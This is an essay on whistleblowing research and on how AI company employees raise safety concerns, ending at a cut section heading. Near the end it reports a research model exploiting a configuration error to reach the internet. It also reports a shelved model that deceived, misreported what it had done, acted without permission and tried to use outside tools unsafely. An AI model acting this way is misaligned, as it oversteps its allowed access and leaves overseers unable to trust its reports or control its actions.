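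If efficacy is a precondition, as Near and Miceli suspected, legal protection may not be enough to make observers report. Suppose a new law cut r in the last case from 0.6 to 0.1. The sum would be 6 − 3 = +3, and an observer who adds up the two sides would report. An observer who first asks whether a report will work would still see a 10% chance of success, and might stay silent.

Observers' estimates of p and r may also depend on how earlier reports turned out. Near and Miceli draw on reinforcement theory, associated with the psychologist B. F. Skinner, which holds that people respond to a situation according to what followed similar ones in the past. If earlier reports brought retaliation and changed nothing, employees will take further wrongdoing as a cue not to act. One badly handled complaint can therefore lower p and raise r for everyone who hears about it.

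### Futility and fear in the surveys

Near and Miceli report that in the first federal survey, in 1980, about 80% of respondents chose efficacy as one of the two most important motives for reporting, and about 40% chose protection from retaliation. More than half of the respondents had seen no wrongdoing that year, so many of them were guessing about what would motivate them.

Observers who had actually kept quiet gave similar answers. In the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's *Whistleblowing and the Federal Employee* (1981), 53% of them cited a belief that nothing would be done, and 19% cited fear of reprisal. Yet only 45% of all employees surveyed were confident that their supervisor would not act against them for reporting, so many silent observers probably saw some risk but didn't count it among their reasons.

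That fits the idea that people report only if they believe reporting will work. It also fits the possibility that people would rather call a report pointless than admit to being afraid. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

Futility was also the main reason for silence on the military base, though in the Canadian survey it was only a little more common than fear. Changes over time are weaker evidence. When the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board followed up its 1983 study, a larger share of observers had reported what they saw, although slightly more employees said they had experienced reprisal or threats. One wouldn't expect this if fear were the main influence, but many other things could have changed between the surveys.

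Two early surveys that Near carried out with Jensen and Miceli found no link between suffering retaliation and being willing to report again. In both, willingness to complain again was closely related to whether people thought managers' attitudes had changed, and Near and Miceli concluded that efficacy seemed to matter more than retaliation.

Both surveys missed people who stayed silent out of fear, and an invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 200 people observe wrongdoing, with S at 40, p at 0.5 and r at 0.4. Half are secure and would lose only 10 if retaliated against, while the other half are vulnerable and would lose 60. The secure observers report (20 − 4 = +16) and the vulnerable ones don't (20 − 24 = −4).

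A researcher then interviews the 100 reporters. Some of them suffered retaliation and now put r at 0.8, but they would still report again, since 20 − 8 = +12. Others saw their reports achieve nothing and now put p at 0.05, so they would not report again, since 2 − 4 = −2. The researcher concludes that failure, not retaliation, discourages reporting, but the interviews leave out the half of the observers whom fear kept from reporting.

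This gap makes the two studies weak evidence about observers in general. But the Board asked silent observers, the group these studies missed, why they had not reported, and they mentioned futility nearly three times as often as fear. The two kinds of evidence cover different people but support the same conclusion. Both rely on people's accounts of their own motives, and Near and Miceli warn that survey respondents have to remember old events and speculate about why they acted as they did.

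Fear matters more in Oelrich's survey of company employees, who probably had less job security than American civil servants. The formula predicts this difference, because a lower C makes r less important. Much of the other evidence also comes from federal employees. For example, Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality* describes an analysis by James Dungan, Liane Young and Adam Waytz of survey answers from more than 42,000 of them. Moral concerns predicted whistleblowing better than fear of reprisal, feelings about their employer or satisfaction with their rewards did.

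The belief that reporting is futile is probably a bigger obstacle than fear of retaliation for people in secure jobs, but the evidence doesn't show whether this is also true for people in insecure jobs. In either group, protection from retaliation will do little to encourage someone to report if they are sure that nobody will act.

### How regulators and employers change the odds

The formula treats p and r as fixed, but they depend on other people's decisions. A regulator decides which complaints to pursue, an employer decides whether to threaten its staff, and each can anticipate the other. Economists have tried to model these choices together.

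Heyes and Kapur (2009), in *An economic model of whistle-blower policy*, ask how readily a regulator should act on tips and how severely it should punish the wrongdoers they expose. They model how employees would behave under competing psychological theories of why people blow the whistle, and find that the best policy depends on which theory is right. In general, the best policy neither imposes the heaviest possible penalties nor routinely pursues every complaint, even when pursuing one costs nothing.

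A heavier penalty can discourage reporting. Suppose the observer in the middle case, who values stopping the practice at 60, would also lose 50 if a huge fine closed the plant and put colleagues out of work. A moderate fine leaves the sum at +21. A ruinous one reduces it to 0.5 × (60 − 50) − 9 = −4, and the observer keeps quiet. A ruinous fine would make an observer who wanted to hurt the employer more willing to report, so a regulator has to know something about people's motives before it can set the penalty. In Arce's *Corporate Virtue*, which uses evolutionary game theory, the extent of wrongdoing and the proportionality of punishment also depend partly on what motivates the whistleblower.

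*Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models whistleblowing under the threat of retaliation. A monitor knows whether an agent is misbehaving and can report it to a principal, such as a regulator. The principal can't verify the report, and the agent can credibly threaten to retaliate against the monitor if the principal intervenes.

If the principal intervenes whenever there is a report and never otherwise, the agent knows that any intervention means the monitor reported. A threat to punish the monitor after an intervention is therefore very effective, and the agent never has to carry it out because the monitor stays silent. The principal hears no complaints and leaves the agent alone. Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that a principal who responds too readily to reports will stop receiving them.

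Their solution is to make the principal's response less informative, for example by sometimes intervening without a report. Suppose a manager gains 10 from a practice, would lose 40 by firing a good employee, and threatens to fire the employee for complaining. If the regulator inspects only after complaints, a threat that works never has to be carried out. If it also inspects 30% of the workplaces that have sent no complaint, the manager will sometimes face an inspection although the employee said nothing. The manager must then fire an employee who may not have complained or reveal that the threat was empty. Keeping the threat credible therefore means an expected loss of 0.3 × 40 = 12, which is more than the 10 gained from the practice.

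A regulator or board can't judge how much serious wrongdoing there is from the number of complaints alone. Suppose that employees at one plant report half of its 10 serious cases, while intimidation at another plant keeps employees from reporting all but 4% of its 50. The first plant produces five complaints and the second produces two, so anyone who sends inspectors wherever complaints are most common will send them to the plant with fewer serious cases. A fall in complaints after a crackdown can likewise mean either less wrongdoing or more effective threats. Chassang and Padró i Miquel show that evaluators can still assess a policy from reports that nobody can verify, provided that they allow for the policy's own effect on what people report.

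*Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) tested a related idea in a field experiment with a large garment manufacturer in Bangladesh. According to VoxDev, the company's senior managers wanted to know how much harassment there was, so the team surveyed 2,245 workers by phone about how their direct supervisors had treated them. Some workers answered direct questions. For others, the survey automatically recorded a random subset of answers as complaints, whatever the worker had said.

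Suppose 5% of workers truly complain and the system turns 20% of the remaining answers into complaints. The recorded rate is 5% + 0.2 × 95% = 24%, so about four in five recorded complaints belong to workers who did not complain, and any worker can plausibly deny having complained. The company can still calculate the true rate as (24% − 20%) / 80% = 5%.

| Harassment by a direct supervisor | Reported when asked directly | Increase with random complaints | Resulting rate (calculated) |
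|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 290% | 5.9% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 271% | 6.7% |
| Threatening behaviour | 9.9% | 45% | 14.4% |

If the higher rates are accurate, direct questions missed nearly three quarters of the physical and sexual harassment but less than a third of the threatening behaviour. The shortfall was four to five percentage points for all three, so similar numbers of people hid each kind. If the company had relied on direct questions, it would have badly underestimated how common physical and sexual harassment were compared with threats. Shame, as well as fear, may explain some of the silence, particularly about sexual harassment. The workers were also answering a survey about their own treatment, which takes less courage than accusing someone by name.

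### When other people know too

The discussion so far has assumed a single observer, but often several people know about the same wrongdoing, and each may hope that someone else will report it. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and game theorists study it as the volunteer's dilemma.

In the middle case, a successful outcome is worth p × S = 30 to the observer and the expected cost of retaliation is 9. Suppose that N people are in the same position, that one report is as good as several, and that they can't consult each other. Anyone who reports gets 30 − 9 = 21. Anyone who stays silent gets 30 if somebody else reports and 0 otherwise. If each person stays silent with probability q, the two choices are equally good when

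q^(N−1) = 9/30 = 0.3

| Observers | Chance that each one reports | Chance that anyone reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 70% | 91% |
| 5 | 26% | 78% |
| 20 | 6% | 72% |

A lone observer is certain to report, but with twenty observers there is a 28% chance that nobody does. Greater seriousness still helps: if S rises from 60 to 200 and the other figures stay the same, the chance that at least one of the twenty reports rises from 72% to 92%.

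The observers in this example care only whether the wrongdoing stops, so they are happy to let someone else take the risk. But an observer who wants a clear conscience can't get one from a colleague's report. If most observers want that, extra witnesses make a report more likely.

People can also report together, a possibility left out of the example. A joint complaint is harder to dismiss, and punishing a group is harder and more conspicuous than punishing one person. At the employer that depends on the wrongdoing, the sum for a lone observer was −12. If five engineers signing the same letter raised the chance of success to 0.3 and lowered each one's risk of retaliation to 0.3, the sum for each would be 18 − 9 = +9, and they would have reason to sign.

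Close ties with colleagues seem to encourage or discourage reporting, depending on whom the report would accuse. Bergemann and Aven (2023), in *Whistleblowing and Group Affiliation*, analysed the 2010 federal survey and ran a separate vignette experiment. People in cohesive groups, whose members like and trust each other, were more likely than people in less cohesive groups to report a wrongdoer outside the group, but less likely to report one of their own. Bergemann and Aven attribute the first result to the support that people in cohesive groups could expect against retaliation. Loyalty to peers can be strong even in organizations that explicitly forbid it. Bergemann and Aven cite a study of the US Naval Academy in which 30% of midshipmen did not report honour-code violations they had witnessed because of this loyalty.

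This is discouraging for the hardest case, in which a team's main product depends on a dangerous practice. The people who understand the danger best are mostly on that team. They could support each other, but by reporting the practice they would be accusing their own group.

### Going outside when nobody inside listens

Most people who report start inside the organization. In 1980, over 78% of federal employees who reported something told their immediate supervisor and 39% told someone higher up. Most apparently went no further. External reports are rare and generally follow a failed internal report, according to Bergemann and Aven.

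Near and Miceli predicted that observers would report wrongdoing outside the organization when internal complaints had failed, when they feared the results of complaining internally or thought it less effective, or when they didn't know the internal procedure. An outside body may have more influence over the organization than its own employees. It may also offer some protection or share the cost of a dispute, as when a government agency acts as the complainant's attorney.

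The formula can cover both steps. For the employer that depends on the wrongdoing, suppose a regulator has a 50% chance of stopping it and going to the regulator carries a 70% risk of retaliation. Reporting straight to the regulator is then worth 30 − 21 = +9, compared with −12 for reporting only internally.

An observer who reports internally first and goes to the regulator if that fails does nearly as well. The internal report fails 90% of the time. By then the employer has punished 60% of those who reported. If it can't punish them again, they risk nothing more by going to the regulator, so that step is worth the full 30 to them. It is worth 9 to the other 40%, for an average of 21.6. The internal report itself is worth −12, so the whole plan is worth −12 + 0.9 × 21.6 = +7.4.

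On these figures, retaliation makes an external report more attractive, because the employer has already carried out its main threat. That is consistent with the Rehg study, in which women who had suffered retaliation were more willing to report externally next time. It also fits Alan Westin's case studies, which Near and Miceli discuss. The great majority of those corporate whistleblowers considered themselves very loyal employees. They had tried to warn managers about practices that could get the firm into trouble, and went outside only after they were rejected and punished.

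An employer that expects this has a reason to listen earlier. If the prospect of an external report raised the chance that an internal report succeeds from 0.1 to 0.4, the two-step plan would be worth 24 − 18 + 0.6 × 21.6 = +19, making it the best option. The employer might also try to discredit the person sooner, so the gain could be smaller.

Rewards for external reporting can strengthen or undermine the threat that employees will go outside if the company ignores an internal report. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How External Whistleblower Rewards Affect Internal Reporting* argues that many employees report internally first because delay may increase the harm and because they assume an independent compliance department will act. A reward gives them a stronger reason to go outside if the department doesn't act, but if the expected reward is too large, they may skip the internal report altogether.

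In the example, someone who goes straight to the regulator is certain to get a reward, while someone who reports internally first gets it only in the 60% of cases where the internal report fails. If the reward is worth R, going straight to the regulator is worth 9 + R and reporting internally first is worth 19 + 0.6R. The observer skips the internal report once R exceeds about 25, a value nearly as large as the loss from retaliation.

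## Do the findings apply to disasters that have not happened yet?

The findings probably apply broadly, but someone warning of a future disaster has a harder case to make. Most people in the studies had seen something that had already happened, such as a false invoice or an act of harassment. An engineer who thinks a product has a small chance of killing many people is worried about something that may never happen. The possible harm is far greater than almost anything in the surveys, which should encourage reporting. But the evidence is usually weaker, and Near and Miceli expect reporting to depend on how clear the evidence is and how clearly the act is wrong, as well as how serious it is.

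The closest evidence comes from inquiries into accidents and near misses, which describe a few cases in detail but give no rates of reporting or retaliation. The suggestions below about whether each would rise or fall are therefore inferred from research on other kinds of wrongdoing.

### What changes when the harm is only a chance

One document can show both that someone padded an invoice and that doing so was wrong. Whether a risky launch is wrong depends on the chance of disaster, which people dispute even when they agree about what the company plans to do.

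An observer's judgment about a possible disaster is unstable because it depends on an estimate of how likely the disaster is. In the formula p × S > r × C, the value of stopping a possible disaster, S, is roughly its probability multiplied by its harm. Suppose an engineer values preventing a disaster at 6,000 and thinks it 1% likely. S is then 60, the same as for the serious wrongdoing in the earlier examples. If a new test persuades the engineer that the chance is only 0.1%, S falls to 6 and there is little reason to report. A witness to a theft seldom has to revise a belief tenfold, but someone estimating a rare failure may do so several times. Ambiguous evidence should therefore lower reporting, and it should also raise retaliation because leaders can more easily convince themselves that the charge is frivolous.

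The conduct may also be lawful. Near and Miceli suggest that observers hesitate when they aren't sure an act is wrong by their own standards, those of their colleagues or those of society. Without a law to set a shared standard, observers have to appeal to company rules or personal conviction, which should make reports rarer. Retaliation should also be more likely, since fewer legal protections may apply. US law for government contractors, for instance, refers to a "substantial and specific danger". *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes broadening this to cover a reasonable belief that the disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely.

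Colleagues who have seen the same data may disagree. Near and Miceli argue that whistleblowers can't stop the act themselves, so they need at least some powerful people to see it as wrong. They add that leaders may use different decision rules or have information the observer lacks. Disagreement should make reporting less effective and so less common. It should also increase retaliation, since whistleblowers without support seem to suffer more.

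Finally, a disaster that has not happened yet has no victims who can confirm the claim. Near and Miceli expect people whom a practice harms directly to act more readily than people who act for the public good. A successful report also removes the best evidence that it was needed. If a company cancels a launch, nobody finds out whether it would have failed, but the cost of cancelling is clear. This should reduce reporting, and it probably increases retaliation slightly because the public has less reason to support the person who complained.

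The size of the possible harm still encourages reporting, since almost all the federal employees surveyed by the Merit Systems Protection Board said a danger to life would matter in deciding whether to report. But it may not be enough, because people on the military base seldom reported safety problems.

### Warnings before the Challenger launch

NASA's space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew members. Cold weather had stiffened the rubber seals, called O-rings, in a joint of one of the booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through the joint.

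In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, wrote to its vice president of engineering that the company risked a catastrophe and the loss of human life unless it made the seals a priority. On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA not to launch below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest previous flight.

NASA officials challenged the Thiokol engineers' data, which the officials later said "didn't hold together", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*. Thiokol's managers then discussed the matter privately, overruled their engineers and recommended the launch. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded in 1986 that the managers had done this to accommodate a major customer. Allan McDonald, who ran Thiokol's booster project, refused to sign the recommendation,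 so his boss signed it.

The officials who decided to launch did not know about Thiokol's original written advice or its engineers' continuing opposition. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. William Lucas, the head of NASA's propulsion centre, said that the reporting chain did not require him to tell them.

The engineers were right, but their evidence was not clear at the time. McDonald told the commission that the data were "not totally conclusive" about the effect of temperature, but that things were going in the wrong direction and the forecast was far outside the company's experience. Robert Lund, the vice president who had received Boisjoly's memo, testified that the engineers had ended up trying to prove the motor would fail, and that they couldn't prove it.

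Some of the ambiguity came from how people looked at the data. On the evening before the launch they mainly compared the flights on which the seals had been damaged, and those had taken place in both warm and cool weather. The commission added the undamaged flights. Seals had suffered heat damage on only 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, but on all 4 of the flights at 63°F or below. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is

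C(7,4) / C(24,4) = 35 / 10,626 ≈ 0.3%

This overstates the evidence a little, because the commission could choose where to divide warm from cold after seeing the results. The pattern is still strong, and it could have been seen before the launch.

The engineers and managers also disagreed about the general risk. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with the higher figures coming from working engineers and the lower ones from managers. Suppose a disaster would cost $4 billion and a postponement $5 million. At 1 in 100, the expected loss from launching is $40 million, so postponing is much cheaper. At 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is $40,000, so launching is cheaper. A manager who sincerely believed the lower figure would overrule the engineers even if he didn't value money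 over lives.

Past success doesn't settle a disagreement like this. If the risk was 1 in 100, as the engineers thought, the chance of getting through 24 flights without losing a shuttle was 0.99²⁴, or 79%. If it was 1 in 100,000, as the managers thought, the chance was almost 100%. Twenty-four safe flights were nearly as likely if the engineers were right as if the managers were. But people find a run of successes reassuring. The commission found that NASA and Thiokol first failed to recognize the problem with the joint, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk.

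Before the launch, Thiokol overruled the engineers who gave warnings but did little to punish them. It gave Boisjoly and McDonald lesser roles after they testified to the commission. When members of Congress protested, it put McDonald in charge of redesigning the joint, while Boisjoly went on leave and never returned to his old work. The retaliation came once the danger was beyond dispute and the warnings had become evidence against the company. One case can't establish a rule, but uncertainty about the danger may protect people who warn internally, because managers have little to fear from a claim they find easy to dismiss.

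### "Chilled" workplaces in nuclear power

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear power plants, calls a workplace "chilled" when workers believe that managers suppress or discourage safety concerns. The NRC treats this as a safety problem even if no accident has followed.

The best-known case is the Millstone plant in Connecticut. In 1992 George Galatis, an engineer there, noticed that the plant routinely moved all of one reactor's fuel into a storage pool during refuelling. The safety analysis behind the plant's licence assumed that it would normally move only about a third, and the pool's cooling might not have been adequate for more. Galatis raised this with his managers over many months, and in 1995 he petitioned the NRC. He said he was harassed at work for his persistence.

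The response at Millstone was large even though no disaster had happened. All three of its reactors were out of service by the spring of 1996, and one never restarted. That year, an NRC review group concluded that the plant's working environment had been unhealthy and intolerant of dissent for years. The NRC then ordered Millstone's owner to hire independent overseers for its handling of employees' concerns before restarting the reactors.

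Like Boisjoly before the launch, Galatis had no victim to point to. But he could show that the plant was doing something its licence had not allowed for, without having to prove that the pool would overheat. A written limit can therefore provide the clear wrongness that Near and Miceli require, even when the chance of harm is uncertain. Thiokol's 53°F might have served the same purpose if NASA had agreed in advance not to launch below it.

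The Millstone case doesn't show how often nuclear workers suffer retaliation, and the owner's other failings contributed to the shutdown. The NRC's approach still differs from that of the employers in most of the studies, because the agency can act on conditions in a workplace before anyone proves that a particular warning was right. In 2016, for example, it wrote to the Tennessee Valley Authority that operators at the Watts Bar plant did not feel free to raise safety concerns.

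### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor led flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated and published its final report in 2020.

The committee found that in 2015 a Boeing engineer asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, a flaw that later contributed to the 737 MAX crashes. The engineer raised this as a technical question, without accusing anyone, and Boeing kept the single-sensor design.

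Boeing's dependence is easier to see than Thiokol's. A selling point of the 737 MAX was that pilots of older 737s would not need expensive simulator training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the training was required. Any safety concern that drew regulators' attention to how differently the new plane behaved could therefore have cost Boeing money.

Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory, raised a separate concern in June 2018. He urged the head of the 737 programme to stop production because exhausted workers under pressure to meet the schedule were making mistakes. Pierson later told the committee that when he said the military would stop for less, the executive replied that the military wasn't a profit-making organization. Boeing kept the line running, and Pierson retired that summer. Investigators have not shown that factory errors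 caused the crashes, so the serious risk he warned about may not have been what caused them.

The committee also published results from a 2016 Boeing survey, conducted before either crash, of employees who checked the company's designs on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration. Of those who replied, 39% perceived potential "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. These employees had an official duty to find safety problems. A duty to speak may have protected the internal auditors in Miceli's survey, but it evidently did not reassure everyone at Boeing.

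All these inquiries have the same weakness as samples of known whistleblowers. If engineers had objected to 100 launches that each had a 1% chance of disaster, about one objection would have preceded an accident. Investigators would have found that objection and praised the engineer who made it, while the others would have looked like needless alarm. The cases are good evidence of how organizations handle uncertain warnings, but they don't reliably show how often such warnings are correct.

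### How AI developers compare with the organizations studied

Frontier AI developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some of their employees worry about catastrophic AI risk, the risk that an AI system contributes to mass death or comparable damage. These employees are more like the Thiokol engineers than like a clerk who sees an embezzlement.

People at AI developers have even less to go on in some ways than Thiokol's engineers did. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that experts have reached little consensus on how hard it will be to make powerful AI systems behave as intended, and warns that new abilities can surprise a model's own developers and that improvements may come in jumps. Thiokol had 24 earlier flights to learn from, although none was as cold as Challenger's last, while each new AI model may be outside everyone's experience.

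Every entry in this table is an inference from studies of other kinds of employer.

| Feature of a frontier AI developer | Expected effect on reporting | Expected effect on retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce staff with good outside options | Higher, unless they resign instead | Lower |
| Unvested equity | Lower | Harsher when it happens |
| Confidentiality duties | Lower, especially to outsiders | Higher, often as discipline for a leak |
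| Belief that the whole industry is at fault | Lower inside the company, possibly higher to lawmakers | Unclear |
| Reliance on training ever more capable models | Lower | Higher |
| A single release that can wait | Higher | Lower |

The main reason for optimism is that skilled staff are scarce. Near and Miceli expect people with good alternatives to report more readily, and employers to be more reluctant to punish people they can't easily replace. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on careers and global problems, makes a similar argument in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies is a real job now*. He says AI companies fear that their staff will come to see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire talent. Wiblin was calling for more pressure on the companies, so he had a reason to emphasize that pressure works.

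Good job options also make it easier to leave quietly, as the accountants in Casal and Bogui's survey were inclined to do in serious cases. An engineer who can quickly move to a rival company may do that instead of spending months on a complaint. Speaking out may also remove that option, because a rival with secrets of its own might not want to hire someone known for disclosing an employer's secrets.

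Equity, however, can make being fired expensive even for engineers who are in great demand. AI developers pay many employees partly in shares that vest, meaning that employees receive them in stages over several years and lose the rest if they leave. Suppose that an engineer was promised $4 million in shares over four years and has stayed for two. If the share price has tripled since the promise, the remaining shares are worth $6 million. A rival that also offered $4 million in shares over four years, at today's price, would pay $2 million over the next two, so leaving would cost the engineer $4 million.

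Near and Miceli anticipated part of this. They argue that employees who are rewarded more than they think they deserve, or could get elsewhere, may feel indebted to the employer and relatively powerless. An employee with shares also loses money if a report succeeds and the share price falls. The amounts at stake are large. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion in late 2026 and had postponed its stock-market listing until the next year. Shares in a private company are usually hard to sell, so a listing may free some employees to speak once they have sold enough of their shares.

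Few of the surveyed employees had confidentiality duties as broad as those at AI developers. A bookkeeper who reports fraud can show an investigator the invoices. An AI researcher trying to show that a model is dangerous may need to reveal its design or test results, which the company has good commercial and security reasons to keep secret. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI's rival Anthropic agreed to give staff of the AI safety non-profit METR access much like an employee's, but excluded model architectures.

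Secrecy also makes retaliation hard to identify. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in 2026, saying they had mishandled sensitive information, which the researchers dispute. A survey of whistleblowers would probably count such a dismissal as retaliation, while the employer's records would list a breach of policy, and neither would establish why the managers acted.

The model fits least well when an employee believes the whole industry is at fault. Near and Miceli define whistleblowing as reporting practices under the employer's control, and no single company controls a race between companies. Suppose that four developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, for a combined chance of 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9%. If a report stops one of them completely, the chance falls only to 3.0%, and the danger could even grow if the others hurry to take that company's customers.

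Employees who blame the whole industry have less reason to complain to a manager, even a sympathetic one, and more reason to approach someone with power over every company, such as a legislator. They would also find moving to a rival less attractive, which reduces the value of their outside options. Their belief could make retaliation more or less likely. An employer may not mind criticism of the whole industry, but it may mind an employee testifying for a law it opposes.

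### How much does a developer depend on a questioned model?

Whether a company can do without a practice depends on which practice the employee wants it to give up. An employee who thinks a model needs another month of testing is asking a frontier AI developer for a delay, while one who thinks nobody should train more powerful models is asking it to abandon its business. Near and Miceli's Proposition 9 implies a much more hostile reaction to the second request, even if both employees are equally worried and polite.

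In August 2026, OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, a forthcoming model, had "critical" abilities to attack computer systems. Instead of going ahead as planned, it expanded testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Its managers had accepted that they should stop some work unless they could exclude the danger, whereas the engineers at Thiokol had to prove that the launch was unsafe.

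Another option was a limited release. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra in September. In its *Safety overview* (2026), the company described Astra as its first model to reach its Critical level for cybersecurity and said it had significantly strengthened its protections. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company restricted the most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers. This let OpenAI sell most of the product without making its riskiest part widely available.

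OpenAI also paused the training of its most capable models in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. It resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). So even a training run could be paused briefly while its conditions were changed.

Holding back a release doesn't remove every risk, though. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a catastrophe could begin during training or while only the company's staff are using a model, for example if someone steals it or it escapes human control. A limited release would not satisfy an employee who fears those outcomes.

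### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The model was supposed to do more complex work in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, with less human help. Researchers raised concerns about it during internal testing, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The model deceived more than its predecessor and at times did not accurately report what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe.

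OpenAI confirmed the decision. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" and that there is "a trade-off" in anything to do with safety and alignment, the effort to make AI systems follow human intentions (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

This is good evidence that a frontier AI developer can give up a planned release when its own staff find a problem. No regulator had ordered OpenAI to do so, no disaster had happened, and the company was competing hard with Anthropic for business customers.

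But nearly every condition in the model favoured stopping. The researchers had test results and an earlier model to compare them with, so their evidence was much clearer than a guess about a rare catastrophe. Testing was apparently part of their job. The faults also made the product worse, because customers don't want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. OpenAI was also under heavy scrutiny after a series of security incidents, so another failure would have done it more harm.

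Scrapping GPT-6.1 also did OpenAI fairly little harm. GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, and Bloomberg reported that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, nearly two months after scrapping GPT-6.1. Losing one version and some time matters in a fast-moving market, but OpenAI's situation was closer to that of the multinational that finds a legal substitute for its bribes than to that of the one that has to close its offices.

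OpenAI's decision also bears only on the half of Proposition 9 about stopping the activity. None of these reports describes how managers treated the researchers who raised the concerns. The absence of complaints is mildly encouraging, but people who want to keep their jobs have good reasons not to complain.

A harder test would be a warning that rests more on judgment than measurement, concerns a danger customers would never notice, and calls for a long halt to training. Competitors might keep training during the halt. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August, OpenAI announced a pause in some of its work days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough for it not to slow down. A company that halts alone for a year loses far more than one that postpones a release for two months, so it depends more on continuing. In that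 situation, I would expect less reporting and more retaliation than OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests.

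## What has happened to AI company employees who raised safety concerns?

Some AI company employees have lost their jobs after raising safety concerns, while others have said equally alarming things in public and kept theirs. In the known cases, graver allegations don't seem to have brought harsher treatment. Employees seem to have run a bigger risk when their employer suspected them of sharing confidential information, although those fired for this call it a pretext.

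### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 after two years on its governance and safety teams, saying the company was neglecting safety in its hurry to build more advanced AI. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticize the company. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity.

Kokotajlo refused, putting the equity at risk. It made up about 85% of his family's net worth, and the press later valued it at $1.7 million to $2 million, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI). AIWI is a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies.

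Anyone who signed also promised not to reveal that the agreement existed, so the public did not learn of it until someone refused to sign. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper described the agreements in Vox. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized and said he had not known that they allowed the company to take back equity. Vox then reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had known about and approved the provisions.

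OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled anyone's vested equity and never would. It also promised to drop the clause from its standard agreements and to release most of the people who had signed it. One estimate is that more than 500 people may have signed, but only five have said publicly that OpenAI released them. Anthropic, which had used similar terms in some severance agreements, dropped them too.

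The agreements applied to people who left whether or not they had complained about anything, so they were not retaliation in the usual sense. They threatened a financial penalty before anyone had spoken out. If OpenAI never cancelled any equity, a survey would have found nobody who lost money for speaking out, yet the threat may have kept hundreds of people quiet. Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model predicts this, because an employer whose threat keeps people quiet never has to carry it out.

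### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The dangers they listed ranged from deeper inequality to a loss of control over AI systems that could end in human extinction. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements, set up anonymous reporting, support open criticism, and not retaliate against staff who share confidential information about risks.

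Seven of the signatories gave their names, and six of those had already left their companies. The seventh, Neel Nanda, still worked at Google DeepMind. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that debate was crucial. It pointed to a hotline for anonymous concerns, which had opened that April. Google did not respond to the press. In July 2024, whistleblowers from OpenAI complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's agreements illegally discouraged staff from warning regulators. Five senators then wrote to Altman. William Saunders, who had signed the earlier letter, testified to the Senate in September. AIWI credits the case with influencing a California law that protects some AI whistleblowers.

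Speaking out doesn't seem to have ruined the signatories' careers. Nanda still leads a research team at Google DeepMind, Saunders and Daniel Ziegler work at Anthropic, and Kokotajlo and Jacob Hilton run research non-profits. This is some evidence against the worry that rival companies won't hire known critics, although Anthropic is probably more willing than most to hire critics of OpenAI. It is weaker evidence about the risk of dismissal, because OpenAI couldn't fire people who had already left.

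### Devin Kim and xAI

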